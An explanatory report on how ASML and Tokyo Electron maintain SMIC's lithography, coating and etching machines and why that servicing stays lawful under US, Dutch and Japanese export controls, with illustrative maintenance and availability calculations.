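# How ASML and Tokyo Electron service SMIC's machines, and how well export controls on chipmaking equipment work

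## SMIC, its foreign machines and the purpose of the controls

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, or foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. It was founded in 2000, is based in Shanghai, and runs chip factories (fabs) in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen. It ranks second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only contract manufacturing, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC ranks first. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on foreign machines. US rules bar American companies from maintaining those machines, while ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan have continued to service theirs under their own governments' rules.

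SMIC's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its largest declared shareholders belong to the Chinese state. At the end of June 2026, China Information and Communication Technology Group, a state-owned telecoms company, held 13.50%. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), a state fund for developing the chip industry, held 6.80%. The fund received most of its stake that month, when SMIC issued new shares to buy the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, that the fund and four other investors owned. Together the two shareholders hold about a fifth of the company, and smaller state-owned shareholders add a little more.

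SMIC's sales are growing fast. They reached a record $9.327 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026), and in the third quarter of 2026 they came to $3.19 billion, a third more than a year before. In that quarter the fabs ran at 97.3% of their capacity, equivalent to 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a fab makes chips. SMIC counts a 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers of the 8-inch size, so its capacity was about half a million 12-inch wafers a month. Chinese customers brought in 90.8% of the revenue, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

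Most of this output is unremarkable. The seven research projects in SMIC's interim report concern chips for cars, displays, phone radios and power supplies. The most advanced is at 28 nm, which leading chipmakers reached in about 2011. The list does not include the chips that worry the US government. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes SMIC engineers in Beijing working around the clock to expand output at 14 nm and 7 nm, and names Huawei as a customer for the 7 nm chips.

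Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs phone processors and AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. US rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, which left SMIC as its main route to advanced chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, forecasts that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet printing machines will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (single chips before packaging) in 2026 for Huawei to package into accelerators. The forecast covers what the machines will be able to print, and actual output may be lower.

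The concern about military use is older. When the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it cited evidence of dealings between the company and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reports that an official told reporters the department had "hard evidence" of SMIC's clients using its chips to support the Chinese military. The department's announcement names no particular chip or weapon, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Later US rules rely less on this claim and more on the general argument that advanced chips have military uses and that China has a policy, military-civil fusion, of moving civilian technology into its armed forces.

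### How a wafer becomes chips

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab builds most of them by repeating the same steps. The first step is deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Tokyo Electron and two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, make these machines.

The wafer then goes to a coater/developer, Tokyo Electron's strongest product, which spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film and bakes it. In early 2023, all the equipment for depositing, developing and baking photoresist came from Japan, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

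The next step is exposure, or lithography. A scanner shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. Only ASML, Nikon and Canon sell such machines for volume production, and ASML leads by a wide margin in machines that print the finest patterns. The wafer then returns to the coater/developer, which washes away the resist that the light has altered and leaves the pattern standing. Fabs usually join the two machines so that wafers pass straight from one to the other, so a fault in the coater can idle a scanner that costs far more.

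In etching, reactive gas or plasma removes the film wherever no resist protects it. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials are the main suppliers of etching machines. Inspection and measurement machines, mainly from the American company KLA, then check for defects and measure the overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern lines up with the one beneath it. The fab strips the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

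ASML supplies machines for one step of the chipmaking cycle, lithography, where it has few rivals. Tokyo Electron supplies machines for several steps and faces American competition in etching and deposition. According to SemiAnalysis in 2023, US firms held most of the world market in deposition, etching and process control. A ban on American equipment alone therefore hurts a Chinese fab and also sends business to Tokyo Electron.

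### Nodes, and what the light can print

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a node and give it a number, such as 7 nm. The metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next in the densest layer, is a better guide to size than this label. On TSMC's processes the metal pitch is 64 nm at the 16 nm node, 40 nm at the 7 nm node and 28 nm at the 5 nm node.

What a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics, through a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

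CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the narrowest line, λ the wavelength of the light, and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and holds a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.25, the narrowest line is about 36 nm. Adding an equal gap gives a pitch of about 71 nm, too coarse for the tightest wires even at the 16 nm node. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Its standard optics have an NA of only 0.33, but the same calculation gives a line of about 10 nm.

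Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and it has delivered none to China. SMIC ordered one, but US pressure blocked the shipment in 2019, as Nikkei Asia first reported.

A chipmaker without EUV has to build fine patterns from coarser ones, a method called multi-patterning. It can split the pattern over several exposures, or it can print widely spaced lines, deposit a film on their sides and etch away the original lines, so that each leaves two behind. Doing that twice gives four. Either way, a single layer of the chip takes extra rounds of processing, with more film deposition, etching and inspection, and often more resist and exposures. The fab needs more machines of every kind for the same number of wafers, and more of them have to be working well at once, since an error in any round can spoil the layer. SMIC reached 7 nm this way, which makes Tokyo Electron's machines more important than the attention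 to ASML tends to suggest.

### Export controls and whom they cover

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chipmaking equipment. It can attach a "presumption of denial" to a class of licences, which in practice comes close to a ban. It can also control what American citizens and companies do abroad, which matters for repair work.

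The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government believes are acting, or are likely to act, against its security or foreign policy interests. Sending them anything subject to US export rules requires a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the first Trump administration's chip controls as mostly "actor-based", with firms such as Huawei added to the list one by one. SMIC was added in December 2020. The Commerce Department set a presumption of denial for licences to send it items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and an official said that SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to make them. SMIC has since made such chips using foreign machines that it acquired before the controls on those machines took effect.

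A listing of this kind leaves a gap, because a machine built in the Netherlands or Japan may never enter the United States. The US addresses this gap with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to US export rules if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The exporter must then determine separately whether the shipment needs a licence, based on the item, destination, use and buyer. In December 2024, for example, BIS issued a rule for semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) that covers specified foreign-made machines bound for China. BIS exempted shipments from a number of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which is a large part of why the servicing has stayed lawful.

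Controls can also be countrywide, applying to every buyer in a country, or entity-based, applying to named firms or factories. The December 2024 package contains both. The SME rule is countrywide because it depends on whether the machine is going to China. An entity-based companion rule depends on whether the deal involves an organisation marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, as some SMIC affiliates have been since 2024.

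One of the main disputes in this field is whether controls work better when they name particular entities or when they cover all of China. Supporters of naming entities argue that most Chinese chipmaking is commercial and that sales to it fund American and allied research. In 2024 a Commerce official spoke of constraining China "without unduly interfering with the continuing trade of technology". Critics reply that a machine barred to one fab can be sold legally to another nearby, and that nobody can be sure where it ends up. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a House Select Committee on the CCP report based on a congressional investigation into the five largest foreign toolmakers, concludes that equipment controls must cover all of China to be effective. The committee did not accuse any of the five of breaking the law. The critics have the stronger point on enforcement. As early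 as October 2022, BIS had to write a policy for cases in which a foreign government prevents BIS inspectors from checking how a buyer uses American goods.

### What the United States has said it wants

The present system began on 7 October 2022. Until then, US equipment policy had worked mainly through lists of companies, but the new rules were based on what a fab makes. They required a licence for items going to any fab in China that produces logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM memory of 18 nm half-pitch or less, or NAND flash memory of 128 layers or more, with a presumption of denial if the fab's owner is Chinese. They also restricted "U.S. persons", including American service engineers, from supporting production at such fabs without a licence.

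BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) stated that the purpose was to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". At a public briefing six days later, the bureau described the purpose more broadly, saying the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) traced that phrase to remarks made the month before by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser.

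By the end of 2024, the wording had changed again. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives "two primary objectives". One is "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare. The other is "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", meaning a chip industry that doesn't need foreign suppliers.

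The first aim should be measured by how many advanced chips China makes and how good they are, and the second by how much of the equipment in its fabs is Chinese. A control can help with one aim and harm the other. A fab that cannot buy a foreign machine probably makes fewer advanced chips this year, but it also has good reason to put up with a poor Chinese machine until the maker improves it. An executive at an equipment supplier to Chinese chipmakers made much the same point to Nikkei Asia, saying "chipmakers have no choice".

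A ban on sales does not affect the machines SMIC already has. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that SMIC had more than a hundred DUV machines, enough for well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm if it used them all for that. The estimate covers only lithography and assumes that SMIC would give up other business, so it is closer to an upper limit than to SMIC's likely output. The same article pointed out that DUV machines need regular servicing and replacement parts from their makers, and that the controls then under discussion did not restrict either.

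SMIC's interim report lists "service supports", parts and core equipment among the things that only a limited number of suppliers in the world can provide and that tighter export controls could cut off. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) told Congress in November 2025 that Dutch and Japanese rules still left advanced Chinese fabs with access to allied tools, components and servicing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) likewise pointed to ASML's servicing of machines already in China and to Tokyo Electron's sales of key inputs.

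The machines SMIC owns will therefore keep making chips as long as someone maintains them. How much of China's advanced chipmaking depends on ASML and Tokyo Electron for that maintenance, and how much would stop if they left?

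## What servicing a chipmaking machine involves

A chipmaking machine begins to wear and drift as soon as it starts running, so people inside the fab maintain it full-time. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff permanently at their customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace parts. Both companies hire engineers in China for this work, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors too. ASML may send specialists from the Netherlands for unusual jobs. The analysis is based partly on conversations with people in government and the chip industry.

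ASML's *Customer support* puts its support staff at about 10,000 worldwide, and the company took in €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025.

### The laser

The parts of an immersion scanner that wear out most predictably are in its light source, an excimer laser. Several thousand times a second, the laser sends an electric discharge through a gas containing argon and fluorine, producing a pulse of 193 nm light. Each discharge also erodes the electrodes slightly and uses up some fluorine, and the light slowly damages the windows and mirrors in its path. ASML's scanners use lasers from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and from Gigaphoton of Japan.

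Engineers replace the worn parts as complete modules. The main ones are the discharge chambers. A modern laser has two, the first of which produces a weak but very pure pulse that the second amplifies. A line-narrowing module keeps the light within a tiny band of wavelengths, because the lens cannot focus a wider band sharply.

Laser makers measure the life of a module in pulses. Cymer (2017) reported that its earlier immersion lasers needed service every 30 billion pulses, which busy fabs reached in seven to eight months, or about 4 billion pulses a month. A laser firing continuously at 6,000 pulses a second would reach 30 billion in 58 days, so the lasers in those fabs were probably firing about a quarter of the time and idle while the scanner moved or changed wafers.

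The table applies the same pace to other parts. The gas figures come from Silicon Semiconductor. The figures for Gigaphoton's older GT61A laser come from Thomasnet's *ArF light source targets immersion lithography tools*, and those for its GT65A come from the technical paper *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes*.

| Job | Interval in billions of pulses | Time at 4 billion a month |
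|---|---|---|
| Gas refill, older Cymer lasers | 0.1 | 18 hours |
| Gas refill, Cymer XLR series | 2 | 15 days |
| Front and rear mirrors, GT61A | 12 | 3 months |
| First chamber, GT61A | 20 | 5 months |
| Amplifier chamber, GT61A | 30 | 7–8 months |
| Chamber, GT65A | 70 | 17–18 months |
| Line-narrowing module, GT65A | 110 | 27–28 months |

Cymer replaces several parts in one stop to reduce interruptions. In 2017 it lengthened its service interval to 40 billion pulses, or about ten months, but offered the upgrade only to customers with a service contract. By 2020 its XLR 960ix laser could run for a year between scheduled stops, according to Photonics Media's *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

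Most of these numbers come from companies that sell lasers, and the numbers sometimes conflict. The paper on the GT65A reports that chamber life rose from 60 to 70 billion pulses, or 17%, while Electronics360 reports a 30% rise for the same laser. The two sources may be comparing it with different earlier models.

The closest thing to an independent estimate of the interval between ASML's maintenance visits is about six months, from an unnamed expert cited in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). The paper, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favors ending the servicing. Older lasers need maintenance about every six months, while the newest can go about twice as long. SMIC bought its scanners over many years, so it probably has a mix of older and newer lasers.

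A laser usually keeps firing after a module passes its rated life, but its output becomes less steady. The lines on the wafer then vary more in width, and the fab has to decide how much variation it can tolerate.

### Water, stages, lens and software

The film of water under the lens requires maintenance of its own. The scanner has to remove dissolved gas from ultrapure water and hold the water's temperature almost constant, because a bubble or a speck can print as a defect and a change in temperature alters how the water bends light. Traces of resist collect on the nozzle that keeps the water in place, just above the fast-moving wafer, so someone has to clean the nozzle regularly and change the filters and seals that go with it.

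Two wafer stages alternate under the nozzle. One carries a wafer through exposure while the scanner measures the next wafer on the other. A Guangdong columnist who writes as "Chengwa" argues, according to Asia Times, that removing a stage without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore. A pseudonymous columnist is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because the scanner uses a map of each stage to correct for its small irregularities, and a replacement has different irregularities.

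The lens also drifts, because light warms it and distorts the image, and the scanner compensates by shifting some of the lens elements. From time to time, engineers reset the whole system by printing test wafers, measuring the overlay and loading new corrections. They have to do this across a group of scanners, because a wafer may go through different machines for different layers.

Replacing the optics is far harder than adjusting them. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors. ASML wrote in its 2024 annual report, as quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that if this supply ended it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

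Much of the repair work starts with data. ASML uses diagnostic software to predict failures and schedule maintenance around the fab's production, and its specialists compare a customer's machines with benchmarks from elsewhere. *Lithography War*, an essay by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims thirty years in lithography, says that China has about 350 immersion scanners and that they generate data which even the fabs running them cannot see.

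*光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event in November 2026 that ASML knows what condition its machines are in through servicing them. Both he and the pseudonymous author oppose a ban on servicing, and the value of the data is part of their case. Still, a fab without the data would have to find some faults by trial and error, which takes time.

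Servicing also requires spare parts, which ASML stores close to its customers. It says it meets more than 99% of requests worldwide within 24 hours. The Select Committee noted that one of the seven repair centres listed in ASML's 2024 annual report is in China, and that news reports described a significant upgrade at the site, in Beijing. ASML also moves scanners for customers, using its own installation engineers and special tooling.

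### Tokyo Electron's machines

Servicing Tokyo Electron's machines is dirtier work, and much less about it is public. The laser makers publish how long their modules last, but comparable figures for Tokyo Electron's coaters and etchers are hard to find, so what follows describes how these types of machines generally work.

In a coater/developer, pumps and nozzles deliver the resist, and a cup catches the excess that the spinning wafer throws off. Technicians change the filters, clean the nozzles and cups, and check the hot plates that bake the resist. A plate that runs slightly hot on one side makes the line widths vary across the wafer. Technicians also realign the robot arms, because a wafer that lands off-centre gets an uneven film.

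The plasma in an etcher erodes the chamber as well as the wafer. It wears down the ring around the wafer's edge and the electrode above the wafer, and it leaves deposits on the walls that eventually flake off onto wafers. To clean the chamber, technicians open it, replace the worn parts, wipe down the rest, pump it back to a vacuum and run dummy wafers until the etching rate settles. They then run test wafers to check whether the chamber is fit for production.

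Deposition machines have a similar problem because the film they lay on the wafer also coats the inside of the chamber. A cleaning gas can remove much of this buildup without anyone opening the chamber, but the parts still wear out.

The last job is matching the chambers, because two running the same recipe rarely etch at quite the same speed. Engineers check the gas flows, power and temperature of each and adjust them until the results match. A fab that cannot match its chambers has to keep sending a batch of wafers back to the same chamber, which leaves others idle.

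Multi-patterning requires closer matching, because the thickness of the film on the sides of the printed lines sets the width of the final lines. At the 40 nm metal pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process, a line is roughly 20 nm wide. A chamber that deposits the film 1 nm too thick therefore makes every line about 5% too wide, and adjusting the scanner can't correct this.

Tokyo Electron also services machines remotely. Its TELeMetrics system analyses machine data to help customers get more use out of their equipment, according to Roger Chang, executive vice president of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, in DIGITIMES.

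### What a fab's own staff can do

A fab's own technicians do much of this work. They run daily checks and test wafers, change filters, and restart machines after simple faults. Many fabs also clean and rebuild their own etching and deposition chambers. Newer lasers refill their gas and do some calibration automatically.

ASML trains its customers to do more of the maintenance themselves, so fab staff already have some of the skills. Its training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan offer courses in troubleshooting and maintaining its machines. Two ASML job advertisements, both titled *Field Service Engineer*, include training customers among the duties. One specifies "routine maintenance", and the other, apparently for a more senior role, specifies "non-routine maintenance".

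It is harder to service a machine without its maker when the job requires the maker's parts, calibration equipment or diagnostic data. According to ChinaTalk, replacing a spent laser takes at least one ASML engineer. Changing a stage or correcting a lens is also harder without the maker. CNAS goes further and says that "only the company can provide" specialised maintenance for immersion scanners, but Fouquet disputes this.

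### Availability, and what a slow repair costs

Availability is the share of time in which a machine is fit to produce. Engineers often calculate it as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time the machine runs between breakdowns. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time it takes to get the machine back into production, which here includes waiting for an engineer or a part. A machine that runs for 90 hours and then stops for 10 has an availability of 90/100, or 0.9. This calculation leaves out planned maintenance, which reduces availability further.

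A scanner's monthly output follows from this:

wafers per month = hourly throughput × 720 × A ÷ exposures per wafer

A scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time would make 250 × 720 × 0.9 = 162,000 wafer exposures in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. If a chip needs 30 exposures on that scanner, this is enough for 5,400 finished wafers. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any SMIC machine.

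| Case | MTBF (hours) | MTTR (hours) | A | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 5,400 |
| Repairs take twice as long | 90 | 20 | 0.82 | 4,910 |
| Repairs take twice as long and breakdowns come twice as often | 45 | 20 | 0.69 | 4,150 |
| One repair in twenty waits 30 extra days for a part | 90 | 46 | 0.66 | 3,970 |

Doubling every repair time reduces output by only 9%, which a fab could make up with one extra scanner for every ten. Output falls much more in the last case, where one repair in twenty has a long wait. That wait adds 720 hours, or an average of 36 hours per repair. A missing part is therefore a bigger risk to a fab's output than a slow engineer, and ASML's 24-hour deliveries probably do more for output than anything else in its service.

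The machines also depend on one another. If the scanner is available 90% of the time, the coater/developer joined to it is available 95% of the time, and the two break down independently, the pair is available only 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). Output drops to 5,130 wafers even though nothing has changed in the scanner.

ASML says that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. In the example, the customer loses about eight finished wafers for each hour the machine is stopped. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, that is around $1,400 a minute, so ASML's claim looks a little high for this scanner but plausible.

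### Overlay drift

A scanner can also ruin many chips while running at full speed. If it prints a pattern too far to one side of the one beneath it, a connection becomes too thin or touches its neighbour. The scanner doesn't stop or sound an alarm. The fab finds the problem in its overlay measurements or, if it measures too few wafers, in electrical tests weeks later.

Suppose a chip survives a given layer if the misalignment stays within 5 nm, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 nm. Fewer than one chip in a thousand then fails at that layer. If the average error drifts to 2 nm, 2.3% fail. With ten such layers, all with the same drift and with independent errors, the share of chips that survive falls from about 99% to 79%. A drift of 3 nm would reduce it to 38%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but in practice, too, the third nanometre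 of drift does far more harm than the first.

A fab can catch some of this in time because it measures overlay after developing the resist and before etching. It can then strip the resist from a bad wafer and print the layer again, which saves the wafer but requires another pass through the scanner. If one exposure in ten needs repeating, the 30 exposures in the example become 33. Output falls to about 4,910 wafers, the same loss as from doubling the repair time, even though the scanner's calculated availability is still 0.9.

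### The evidence on SMIC

No service contract or repair log for an SMIC fab is public. The available evidence consists of statements and findings about China, a few of which directly concern SMIC.

ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in November 2023 that the Chinese business would focus on maintenance and service and would hire for it over the next two years (Fan, 2023, *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says*). In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's outgoing chief executive, told Reuters of the restricted machines already sold to Chinese customers, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). He added that the restriction on U.S. content affected only a limited number of systems, and that ASML could install and service everything else it had sold.

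Wennink did not say which parts he meant by US content. Cymer's lasers are an obvious candidate, since the company is based in San Diego. In November 2026, Fouquet spoke of leaving China's fabs as something that might happen, so the servicing was evidently continuing. But none of these statements mentions SMIC.

The official findings name SMIC, though they concern sales more than repairs. The Select Committee found that SMIC's Beijing company was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Four of the five also had other SMIC companies among their top customers. Those companies include SMIC South China, and the committee's report places 7 nm production lines at "SMIC South". The report does not identify the four toolmakers, but since only one of the five is left out, they must include ASML or Tokyo Electron, and perhaps both.

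The committee also concluded that the toolmakers had sold "maintenance services" along with equipment to restricted Chinese companies, but it did not break the figure down by customer. Its most detailed evidence on repairs is about two other chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, which it links to Huawei. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to them and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. The applications show that ASML was trying to support advanced customers with American goods as well as Dutch ones, but they do not show what reached SMIC.

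The US spent months in 2024 trying to stop companies from servicing sensitive chipmaking machines in China, which also suggests that the servicing was continuing. In April, the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch government to make companies stop servicing such machines if Chinese customers had bought them before the Dutch controls took effect that January, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*, which draws on Reuters, names SMIC as a user of these machines. The US was still pressing in September, according to TechCentral.

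CNAS stated in December 2025 that ASML "actively services machines in China". The company is allowed to do basic maintenance there but not upgrades that would materially improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron can both still service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips.

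The laser figures support the same conclusion. Even the longest-lived module in the table lasts little more than two years in a busy fab, and SMIC's fabs were running at 97% of capacity in late 2026. Any scanner that SMIC has kept busy since before 2024 has almost certainly had new laser modules since then. ASML could have fitted them, since it had the parts and, by Wennink's account, permission to service the machine.

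ASML may not have done all of the servicing itself. Chinese fabs have also turned to third-party engineers and grey-market parts for older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. ASML almost certainly services scanners at SMIC's ordinary fabs and very likely does so at the advanced ones, perhaps except for some repairs that need American parts.

The evidence that Tokyo Electron services SMIC's machines is weaker. SMIC's Beijing company is one of Tokyo Electron's larger Chinese customers, and the machines need too much routine attention for Tokyo Electron to stop servicing them after the sale. For the advanced fabs, the evidence is mostly ChinaTalk's account, which shows that Tokyo Electron's engineers are free to work there but not how often they do.

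## Why the servicing has been lawful

ASML and Tokyo Electron can work in fabs where American toolmakers cannot, because three governments regulate repairs in different ways. The United States controls American goods wherever they go and what American companies and citizens do abroad. The Netherlands controls exports of certain ASML scanners and of items ASML makes specially for them. Japan controls exports of listed types of equipment. A repair may need permission from one government, two, or none.

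| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | American companies, and anyone sending American goods | Exporters in the Netherlands, mainly ASML | Exporters in Japan, including Tokyo Electron |
| Which machines | Any machine in an advanced Chinese fab | Immersion scanners from the NXT:1970i and 1980i upwards, and EUV | 23 types of equipment, with later additions |
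| Which fabs | Fabs making advanced chips, and companies on the Entity List | The government decides licence by licence | The government decides licence by licence |
| Spare parts | Licence for any American part going to an advanced fab, normally refused | Licence for parts made specially for a covered scanner | Licence if the part itself is on the control list |
| Engineers' work | American companies need a licence at advanced fabs | Licence for specialised software and technology, but apparently not for labour alone | Licence for listed technology, but apparently not for routine work |

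### The American rules

SMIC's Entity List entry of December 2020 also covers ten related companies. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) requires a licence to send SMIC or any of them items subject to US export rules, including spare parts. BIS presumes denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and decides all other applications case by case.

The rule does not specify which items are "uniquely required", as Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* points out. Few machines serve only one node (an etcher that works at 7 nm also works at 28 nm), so a supplier could argue that hardly anything it sold was uniquely required for the finer chips. This probably seemed a small problem at the time. A Commerce official called the restrictions pre-emptive because SMIC was still "primarily producing at higher, older legacy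 technology nodes", according to Export Compliance Daily.

The October 2022 rules, which depend on what a fab makes, closed much of this gap. Without a licence, "U.S. persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) could no longer ship foreign-made items to an advanced Chinese fab, help anyone else do so, or service such items there, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2022). Until then, an American engineer could lawfully repair a Dutch machine with Dutch parts. US toolmakers withdrew their engineers from advanced Chinese fabs within days of the rules' release.

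A year later BIS (2023) responded to public comments on the equipment controls and revised them, adding exclusions to the limits on US persons, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The most important exclusion for ASML and Tokyo Electron covers their American employees. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's continuously updated online version of the regulation, exempts individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or in one of two groups of partner countries, A:5 and A:6, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) puts Japan in group A:5, which also includes the Netherlands.

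Under this rule, an American employed by ASML therefore needs no licence to repair an ASML scanner in SMIC's most advanced fab. The exclusion covers only individuals, so an American company still needs a licence to service foreign-made machines there, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The limits on servicing are much looser at fabs that make only older chips.

Spare parts come under a separate rule. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item subject to US export rules if the sender knows it will help make chips at an advanced Chinese fab. The rule sets no minimum value, so it covers a rubber seal as well as a laser. If the sender doesn't know what the fab makes, chipmaking equipment and its parts still need a licence. BIS again presumes it will deny applications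 for Chinese-owned fabs.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can run an older line under easier terms next door to an advanced one. Since December 2024, however, if a building is connected to an advanced one and the company makes chips across both, BIS has treated it as advanced too unless the exporter can show that it is not.

### The December 2024 exemption

The two foreign direct product rules of December 2024, one countrywide and one for "Footnote 5" companies, apply to specified machines and components that depend on American technology or on factories using American tools. A machine can also fall under the rules because it contains a chip made in such a factory.

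That last condition covers almost everything. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), BIS presumes that at least one American tool was used to make any given chip. An exporter must therefore treat any machine that contains a chip as probably within the rule, and scanners, coaters and etchers all contain many.

But BIS exempted most goods coming from a list of friendly countries. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan. BIS explained that the governments on the list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have their own authority to control the important machines.

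By BIS's reading, the United States could claim jurisdiction over most of the machines and many of the parts that ASML and Tokyo Electron send to China, but it has chosen not to. The exemption does not cover American-made parts. Even if the exemption were removed, the two rules cover goods, so they would not by themselves stop a Dutch engineer from adjusting a scanner without supplying anything.

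The exemption also doesn't cover some transfers of goods already in China. A Dutch company's subsidiary needs a US licence to transfer certain machines within China to a Footnote 5 company, including scanners of the NXT:1970i and 1980i class. For example, ASML's Beijing subsidiary could not move a used 1980i from another Chinese chipmaker to a Footnote 5 SMIC fab without a BIS licence. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab that ordered it doesn't count as a transfer.

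### SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries

Entity List restrictions generally apply to the companies named on the list, not to other companies they own. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule", under which any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies would face the same restrictions as its owners.

BIS suspended the rule less than two months later, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was initially set to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). BIS has since extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026), so the rule was still on hold in early December 2026.

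During the suspension, BIS again treats a subsidiary as "legally distinct" from its owner, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. This could help fab companies that SMIC has founded since 2020, provided BIS has not listed them by name. It makes little difference to an advanced fab, because the rule on parts applies there regardless of the company's name.

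BIS tightened its chip rules again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new controls on remote access to AI chips and on the design and fabrication of advanced chips.

### The Dutch rules

The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, in September 2023. ASML kept shipping some of them until the end of the year but told Chinese customers not to expect licences after 1 January 2024, according to Taipei Times (2024). TechCentral's *Netherlands blocks ASML exports to China* (2024) reported that the government also partly revoked an export licence around that date. Accounts therefore differ on whether the Dutch controls began in September or January.

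The first Dutch requirement left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are older but still suit SMIC's purposes. Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* noted that ASML's product brief for the 1980i advertises "a cost-effective solution for advanced nodes".

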